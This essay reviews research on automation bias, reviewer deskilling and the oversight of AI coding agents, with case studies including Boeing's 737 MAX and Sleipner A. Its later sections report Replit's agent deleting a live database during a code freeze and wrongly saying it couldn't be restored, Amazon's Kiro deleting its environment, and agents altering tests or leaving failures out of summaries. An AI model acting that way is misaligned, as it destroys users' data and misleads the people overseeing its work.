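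Written advice is harder to check. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A respected colleague's code may therefore mislead reviewers just as easily as AI-written code.

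Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where people can easily check its output. A flagged spot shows a doctor where to look, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In pull requests, an AI comment that a line will crash on an empty list is easy to verify, while a claim that a new design will handle the expected load is not.

### Rare targets and planted ones

Security screeners also face a difficulty that doesn't depend on automation. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects, much as a screener looks for a weapon in a bag. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

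Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, explains how this can happen without any loss of eyesight or skill. Suppose each bag gives the screener an impression of danger, x. For harmless bags, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For dangerous bags, the mean is d, so d measures how well she can tell the two apart. She searches a bag if x exceeds a threshold k. Then

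share of threats caught = 1 − Φ(k − d)

share of harmless bags searched = 1 − Φ(k)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With d = 2 and k = 1, she catches 84% of threats and searches 16% of harmless bags. If she raises k to 2, she searches only 2% of harmless bags but catches just 50% of threats, though her ability to tell them apart is the same.

A screener who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would set

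k = d/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d

where p is the share of bags that contain a threat. At p = 50%, k is 1. At p = 1%, k is about 3.3, and she catches only 10% of threats. She should use the lower threshold only if a missed threat is much worse than a needless search, which it obviously is at an airport. In follow-up experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people mostly do shift their threshold when targets become rare, and that several ways of getting them to shift it back failed.

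The method that worked was short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback, which let people keep a better threshold for reporting targets when targets became rare again. This is the best laboratory support for threat image projection, the airport version of sentinel tasks. The planted pictures of weapons make threats seem more common. Screeners learn right after each picture that it was artificial, which gives them feedback and lets the airport score each screener.

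It is harder to establish whether the system helps screeners find real weapons. Bombs in luggage are far too rare for an airport to compare detection with and without the system. Screeners may also learn to recognise the stored pictures. Covert tests, in which inspectors carry real objects through a checkpoint, would be better evidence than scores on the pictures.

The theory also implies that if planted errors only lower the threshold, reviewers will flag more good work as well as more faults. Suppose ten of 1,000 changes are faulty and d is 2. Lowering the threshold k from 2 to 1 catches about three more faults and raises about 135 more false alarms. A firm that plants errors should therefore record false alarms as well as catches.

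Bainbridge warned in 1983 against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid worsened performance because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Threat image projection largely avoids this loss of trust, since the planted threat appears in the bag and doesn't reflect the machine's reliability. A bug planted in an agent's code makes the agent look less reliable than it is, unless the firm immediately discloses that it planted the bug.

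### Doctors who rejected bad advice

People don't always follow faulty automation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports on 38 intensive-care physicians who worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients, the physician examined the evidence and chose doses of two drugs before seeing an AI recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians would have stopped 83% of these, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion.

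The physicians had no time pressure and spent about seven minutes on each patient. They also committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's, so they had something to compare it with. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to reject. The AI's explanations seem to have contributed little, because the physicians did not look at them more when the advice was unsafe.

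The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. That rate is tolerable when a third of the recommendations are unsafe, as in this study. If only 1% were unsafe, then out of 1,000 recommendations the physicians would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 safe ones. Few hospitals would accept 35 needless interruptions for each useful one, and the physicians would probably raise their threshold for stopping a recommendation and miss more unsafe ones.

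*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) found much weaker resistance to wrong AI recommendations. The study gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases online, with AI recommendations that were wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so they could see that it was wrong in just over half of the cases.

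In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for the intensive-care physicians and 1.0 for the online participants, so the physicians were better at telling good advice from bad. They were also more willing to reject advice in general. The physicians were specialists working on their own kind of case, and the errors in the advice were obvious. Most of the online participants were nurses, and Choudhury and colleagues did not verify their credentials. The online participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted the wrong ones anyway.

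Doctors can also rely on AI too little, as Küper and colleagues (2025) found among dermatologists. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little. A team that treats every rejection of AI work as good oversight would not notice when reviewers reject correct work.

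### Does accountability help?

Making people answer for their accuracy can reduce automation bias. In an experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants who were told they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar effect among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable one, unless the experimenters held them accountable.

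In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in modern cockpits and found that imposed accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. A conscientious character may explain both the feeling and the checking.

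Professionals may gain less from being held accountable in an experiment because they already expect to answer for their work. The same could be true of engineers, since Choudhuri and colleagues found no clear link between feeling accountable and insisting on sign-off. Adding a name to an approval form may therefore make little difference in a team that already takes responsibility seriously. Asking reviewers to explain what they checked makes them answer for the quality of the decision, which is closer to what Skitka and her colleagues tested.

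### From cockpits and clinics to engineering review

Faults were far more common in these experiments than in most engineering work. Automation failed on 12% of events for Skitka's students, 30% of test cases for Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, and over half of Choudhury and colleagues' cases. If agents get only a few changes in a hundred wrong, reviewers will see bad advice much less often but will probably be worse at spotting it. Based on this research, one would expect the decline in Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

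Engineering reviewers also have to divide their attention. At the firm He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers had their own projects to finish. Their work looks more like flying by hand while watching gauges than like spending seven unhurried minutes on one patient. For its riskiest changes, a company could recreate the better conditions by having the reviewer sketch a design before seeing the agent's.

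But engineers, unlike pilots, can often stop. Bainbridge noted that a plant can shut down when something goes wrong if doing so is cheap, whereas an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. A pull request can wait until tomorrow, and a team can usually roll back a faulty release. Engineers can't roll back a bridge design once the concrete has set, but they have months to check it beforehand. Permission prompts are the part of software work most like a cockpit, because the agent is waiting, the developer is busy and a deleted database may be gone for good.

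Engineers also have tests, which can show a fault that nobody would notice by reading the code. But in Skitka's experiment, students followed most of an aid's wrong instructions even though gauges they knew to be accurate were on the same screen. A test report that a busy reviewer can ignore may not help much more than those gauges did. If a failing test blocks the merge automatically, the fault stays out even when the reviewer has stopped looking.

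## Studies of whether reviewers keep the skill to review

A reviewer may approve a faulty change because she didn't look closely or because she couldn't recognize the fault. A firm can improve attention within weeks, for example by giving reviewers fewer changes or planting errors for them to find. Lost judgment takes much longer to rebuild, and the people who could teach it may have left by then.

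One way to tell whether a reviewer has lost the skill or just isn't using it is to give her a change with a known fault, tell her it has one, and leave her undisturbed for an hour. If she finds the fault, she has the skill but hadn't been using it. If she can't, she has either lost the skill or never had it, depending on whether she used to find similar faults. Researchers rarely run this test, so they usually have to infer the explanation from other evidence.

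### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who get used to AI do worse without it.

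In late 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. A trial schedule then determined which days the software ran. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with AI-free examinations from the three months after. Nineteen doctors, with nearly 28 years' experience on average, performed these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before installation and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

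The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were typically three years younger, which lowers the expected rate of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients probably remain, and that it is unclear whether the schedule assigned all the later patients who were examined without AI.

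Zhou also points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help show whether they were looking less. Looking less seems likelier than lost judgment, because three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled less when AI was running, so the doctors may have picked up a habit of searching less. However, in patients with at least one adenoma, they found 1.9 on average both before and after, which would also fit a simpler explanation, that fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

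If the drop is real, the trials in which AI improved detection may overstate its benefit. A combined analysis of 20 trials found a gain of 8.1 percentage points. If the detection rates of the doctors working without AI in those trials had fallen by six points, about three-quarters of the gain would reflect their decline rather than the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou considers it hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

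### Studies that found no lasting loss

Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years through 4,712 colonoscopies, some done with AI and some without. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in their AI-free examinations, and weaker ones showed no significant change. But doctors learn from ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

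In February 2026, the journal published letters about a different result in the same data. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggested that the AI draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. The *Reply to Henry and East* answered that there were few cancers in either group (31 and 16) and that they averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference.

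The reply is plausible, because an experienced doctor is unlikely to overlook many growths of that size. The patients examined without AI probably had more cancer to begin with. But if so, the researchers' matching left an important difference between the groups, and other differences could also affect the reassuring result.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a better design for detecting lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

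| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's polyp detection changed significantly between the first and last phases. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors also did no better while using the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

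Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the decline may be temporary, which would be more consistent with doctors looking less carefully than with their losing ability. A temporary decline would still matter for engineers, who are unlikely to stop using agents.

### What pilots forget

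Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did.

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested the manual and mental flying skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

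Reviewing code is much closer to those mental tasks than to handling the controls. If the same pattern holds, an engineer who follows what her agent is doing will keep more of her judgment than one who watches videos until it finishes, and years of not paying attention could leave an engineer unable to review the work. But neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so the weaker pilots may have been weaker before they started using it.

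### Programmers who don't learn the code

Most of the evidence on programmers concerns knowledge they never acquire. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements but did worse on questions about their own code.

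| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users did only slightly better than guessing at recognising their own code. Recognition matters little in review, since a reviewer has the code in front of her, but she does need to know what the code is for. The last question, about the effect of a change, is perhaps closest to review, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest it may have been too easy.

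The students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. These estimates are based partly on correlations, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how well students understood the code. Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file understood their code better than those who accepted them automatically, but still scored below the chatbot group's average.

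*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured whether people learned a skill they could use again, whereas the previous experiment measured whether they understood one program. In this randomised experiment, run through an Anthropic fellowship programme, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

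The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest for debugging (finding and explaining errors in code) and smallest for reading code. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug.

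Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Four developers who handed all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

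The group without AI did better at every level of experience, and over half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior. A senior engineer's judgment could therefore become outdated even if she forgets nothing, because she never properly learns the libraries her agents start using. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported using the debugger less and reading less documentation when they worked with AI, so they get less of the practice that seems to have helped Shen and Tamkin's participants.

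### Where the next reviewers come from

Junior engineers traditionally learn to judge code by writing simple programs and having seniors correct them. If agents write those programs, firms may hire fewer juniors and later run short of seniors. Juniors can't easily skip to reviewing. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the function.

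In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom probably explain part of the fall. But employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI also fell relative to that of other workers at the same firms, which is harder to explain by those two factors. These figures predate the coding agents of 2026, so they can't show how firms have responded to them.

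A shortage of senior reviewers would take years to appear. Suppose a company has 100 of them, five retire each year, and a junior needs five years of training to replace one. If the company halves its junior hiring, it still has 100 reviewers five years later, because juniors hired before the cut keep finishing their training. It then loses 2.5 reviewers a year, so ten years after the cut it has about 88. The company would find little warning in its usual records. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use are much better at capturing how people apply existing skills than whether they are forming new ones.

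The supply of skilled reviewers could hold up if enough junior engineers use AI to learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and distinguished those who used AI to help them practise from those who had it do the work instead. Both groups can produce the same work, but contests that ban AI appear to admit the first group and exclude the second.

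Firms may find it hard to tell skilled engineers from less skilled ones by their agent-assisted work. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with stronger backgrounds built better websites when they used the chatbot, but not when they used the agent. A manager who promotes people based on agent-assisted work could end up with senior reviewers who lack the skill to review.

### Practising on planted faults

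If juniors no longer make and fix their own mistakes, an engineering firm could put old bugs back into a copy of its code and have juniors find, explain and repair them without an agent. Airlines already do something similar with simulators, where crews rehearse failures they may never face in service. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors have periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately.

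Shen and Tamkin's debugging result gives some reason to expect that training engineers on planted faults would help. But none of these studies trained engineers this way and then measured how many natural faults they caught. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, bursts of practice mainly made searchers more willing to report rare targets, so the practice addressed attention more than skill.

Exercises also suit some faults better than others. A junior engineer can learn in an afternoon why a function crashes on an empty list, but learning why a database design fails as traffic grows usually means working with the design until it fails and then fixing it. One AI-free day a fortnight would also take a tenth of an engineer's hours from other work, and a firm under competitive pressure might be reluctant to give up that time.

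### Did engineers lose control when they stopped reading assembly?

Engineers have given up a reviewing skill before. Early programmers wrote machine instructions themselves. From the 1950s, compilers took over this work by translating higher-level code into those instructions. Few engineers today could check a compiler's output, yet they still control what their software does. If agents turn out to be like compilers in this respect, reviewers may be able to stop reading code just as safely.

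In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) consider compilers a useful precedent but a limited analogy. As reading compiled instructions became impractical, researchers developed other ways to check compilers: correctness proofs in the 1960s, standard test suites in the 1970s, checks on individual translations in the 1990s, and later fully verified compilers and automated comparisons between compilers. People kept control because they spent decades building these substitutes for reading, and some specialists can still read assembly when a substitute fails.

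Those substitutes work because a compiler follows a fixed specification, the definition of the programming language. If the language allows only one answer for a valid program, and two compilers turn that program into software that gives different answers, at least one compiler is wrong. But if the owner of an online shop asks two agents to stop it charging customers twice, one might ignore the second press of the payment button and the other might refund the second payment. Comparing them can't show which is wrong, because the request didn't specify which fix to make. An agent has to infer what the owner wants, and somebody who understands both the shop and the code has to judge whether it inferred correctly.

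Ferris and Bonilla note that agents also act on live systems and can change the tests meant to check them. The comparison with compilers is strongest where a proof checker can verify the code against a precise specification. In those cases, engineers may well be able to stop reading code if they keep the skill of writing and judging specifications.

Ferris and Bonilla describe a case that comes close to testing the reply. A woman without software training used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. She couldn't usefully review the code, so she tried each feature on a private copy, approved every release herself and kept the agents away from production data. She said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," so she also had faults recreated to see whether the tests would catch them.

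This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended, but failed most clearly for things she couldn't. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run without establishing that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm, and another report left missing checks out of its pass rate. One monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly "repaired" it, disrupting the platform. She had kept control over what was released, but to judge whether the backups were safe, she needed a person or tool with knowledge of how backups fail.

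## Case reports of engineering decisions that were delegated and poorly checked

Accident inquiries can often reconstruct what each person knew when they approved a decision, which logs and experiments leave out. Four cases have left enough evidence to compare. Two involved no AI. A regulator delegated checks to Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX, and engineers relied on a computer's stress analysis when they designed the Sleipner A offshore platform. The other two are a database deletion by the software company Replit's coding agent and a series of outages at Amazon.

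| Case | Who had the right to decide | Who had the information | What let the fault through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | The US aviation regulator | Boeing engineers | Certification, partly by Boeing employees |
| Sleipner A | The platform's designers | Nobody, because the stress analysis was wrong | Detailed design that relied on the same analysis |
| Replit | The customer | The agent | An instruction that nothing enforced |
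| Amazon's retail site | An engineer | Nobody, because the agent used an outdated document | Amazon hasn't described the check |

### How a regulator lost track of a design

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

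The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the certification work on its behalf. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA initially delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans and later delegated more. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, an automated flight control function, but later delegated those too. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, and also covered Boeing's other aircraft.

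The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but different groups within it each had only part of the information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces part of the problem to a meeting in 2013. Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to this plan.

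Boeing had created MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres, but in March 2016 its managers approved a version with more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

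Boeing's paperwork would not have alerted the FAA to MCAS's low-speed function. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe that function, and it spread the description of MCAS over several documents. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

### An assumption about human attention

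Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on pilots to correct a malfunction. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so an unwanted activation would move it by

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees

before the pilot responded, which Boeing considered manageable. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". By then, the surface could have moved more than twice as far. The House committee found that four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this test, and it found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

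The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the FAA's reaction times. The three-second figure dated from decades when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and the panel doubted that pilots still watched as closely now that automation was much more reliable. Boeing was therefore relying on the kind of attention that declined in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiments when automation usually worked.

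Boeing's delegates noticed two important problems with MCAS before the aircraft entered service. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. The FAA's (2022) summary of its later review listed the single sensor and the repeated commands among its first three safety issues, along with how far MCAS could move the tail surface. But the 2016 concerns did not reach the FAA, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still dependent on one sensor.

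Boeing's delegates had the skill to detect the faults but lacked independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, so it is reasonable to treat its harsher judgments of Boeing and the FAA with some caution. But the international panel also found signs of undue pressure. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that the structure of Boeing's delegated organisation didn't make its staff independent enough. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, which still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

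### What the 2020 law changed

None of these reviews concluded that the FAA should stop delegating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged, but thought more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

According to the Office of Senator Cantwell's *Aircraft Certification, Safety and, Accountability*, Congress's 2020 reform law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, or face penalties of up to $1 million. Before delegating work on safety-critical features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve the manufacturer's delegates itself and give them advisers within the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*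 adds that the law forbids putting undue pressure on delegates or giving them unrelated work.

In mid-2026, two of the 14 recommendations from a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General were still open, including one to update the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft.

The case is about delegation between people, but an approval of an agent's work can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a developer approves a plan for an agent to write a program that detects duplicate payments. Two hours later, the agent has extended the program to refund them automatically, but its summary still describes the work as "duplicate payment detection". Someone who approves the summary may not realise that the program can now send money. By analogy with the 2020 law, the agent's tools should report any new power the software gains, and a person should then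 approve the software again.

Pressure on delegates matters less when the delegate is an AI. Boeing's employees had careers to protect, and some knew about the danger. An AI agent has no job to lose, but it can leave a failed test out of its summary, and there may then be no person who knows about the failure. Whistleblower protections would not help in that case.

### A stress calculation nobody checked by hand

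The Norwegian oil company Statoil commissioned the Sleipner A platform for a gas field in the North Sea. Its base, a cluster of hollow concrete cells, sank in a fjord in August 1991 while builders were adding ballast to lower it in the water. Water pressure had broken the wall of a tricell, a triangular space where three cells meet. Nobody was injured, but SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, put the total economic loss at about $700 million. Vielvoye (1991) reported in *Mishaps Dominate Weather Window Activity News off Northwest Europe* that the structure itself was worth $194 million.

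The designers had used finite element analysis, a method that divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each one approximately. They divided this one into 23,000 pieces. According to SINTEF, the analysis underestimated the shear stresses in the tricell, which tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next, by 47%. The true stress was therefore

1 / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 1.9

times the calculated one. Another account, from the engineering-simulation association NAFEMS, gives an error of about 45%, which would make the true stress 1.8 times the calculated one.

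The next stage of design did not correct the error, because it used the forces from the analysis. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the failed wall had no stirrups (steel loops that resist shear) because the analysis had made them seem unnecessary. Extending the stirrups higher up the wall, or making certain other steel bars about half a metre longer, would have let the tricell withstand about 20 metres more water.

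Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* reports that Statoil's investigators attributed the loss to the combination of the faulty analysis, poor detailing of the reinforcement, and the lack of a separate design for the joint where the cells met. A separate design could have acted as an independent check. Instead, the joint got the same shear reinforcement as the walls between the cells.

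An engineer could have found the error with a short hand calculation. Water at pressure p pushes on a wall of span L with a force of pL for each metre of the wall's height. The two ends share that force equally, so the shear force at each end is

V = pL/2

The water pressure p is about 600 kilonewtons per square metre at a depth of 60 metres. If the wall spans 4 metres, the shear force V is about 1,200 kilonewtons per metre of height. An analysis that underestimated V by 47% would give about 640 kilonewtons per metre, and any engineer should notice the difference.

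The computer was still needed for other parts of the problem. NAFEMS (2016) points out that the bending and the forces along the wall are harder to find by hand because they depend on the relative stiffness of the parts, but it recommends estimating forces by hand wherever possible. Stresses from a finite element program don't necessarily balance the load on the structure, particularly if the pieces are too large or badly shaped. A hand calculation starts from that balance, so it doesn't share the program's error.

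The same kind of check could help with agents' designs. A reviewer who can't follow an agent's analysis of a payment system can still check that the money leaving customers' accounts equals the money reaching the shop plus fees. But she needs to know that these totals should match, as the designers of Sleipner A needed to know that the wall must carry the full water load.

According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder's own inquiry reached the same main conclusion as the other investigators, and tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed the cause. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) reports that teaching then put more emphasis on basic structural mechanics and that engineers coordinated their preliminary designs better with the computer analysis. Engineers kept using the software, and the profession tried to restore the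 judgment they needed to question its results.

### An instruction that the agent ignored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building a product with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted his live database without asking him. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

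Lemkin had the right to decide, and he had set a sensible rule for using it. But the rule was only a text instruction to the model. The agent still had access to the live database and could delete data from it without his approval.

He also relied on the agent to assess the damage. According to his post, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. The press widely quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action without any reliable record of its cause.

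Replit responded mostly by changing what its agent could do. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its restoration tools and building a mode in which the agent could only plan. Masad also promised a code freeze that the agent would have to obey, according to Tom's Hardware. Separating the databases is the most important change because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction and nobody is watching.

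### Amazon's disputed outages

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had caused two outages at its cloud business, AWS. In the more serious one, in December 2025, engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. According to Reuters' summary of the report, this interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

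Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the interruption as brief and limited to one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. According to The Decoder, Amazon said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. In a post quoted by Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". But it also said that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, so part of the disagreement may be about which incidents count as AWS events.

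The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and, if the Financial Times is right, the agent chose to delete the environment. As Amazon argues, a person with the same permissions could have done the same thing. But an engineer who has handed the task to an agent may not know that a deletion is about to happen, and so may lose the chance to reconsider that doing it by hand would give. AWS later announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review.

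The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which went down for nearly six hours in March 2026 after what the company called an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems, and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of an internal document for the meeting, and that the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes.

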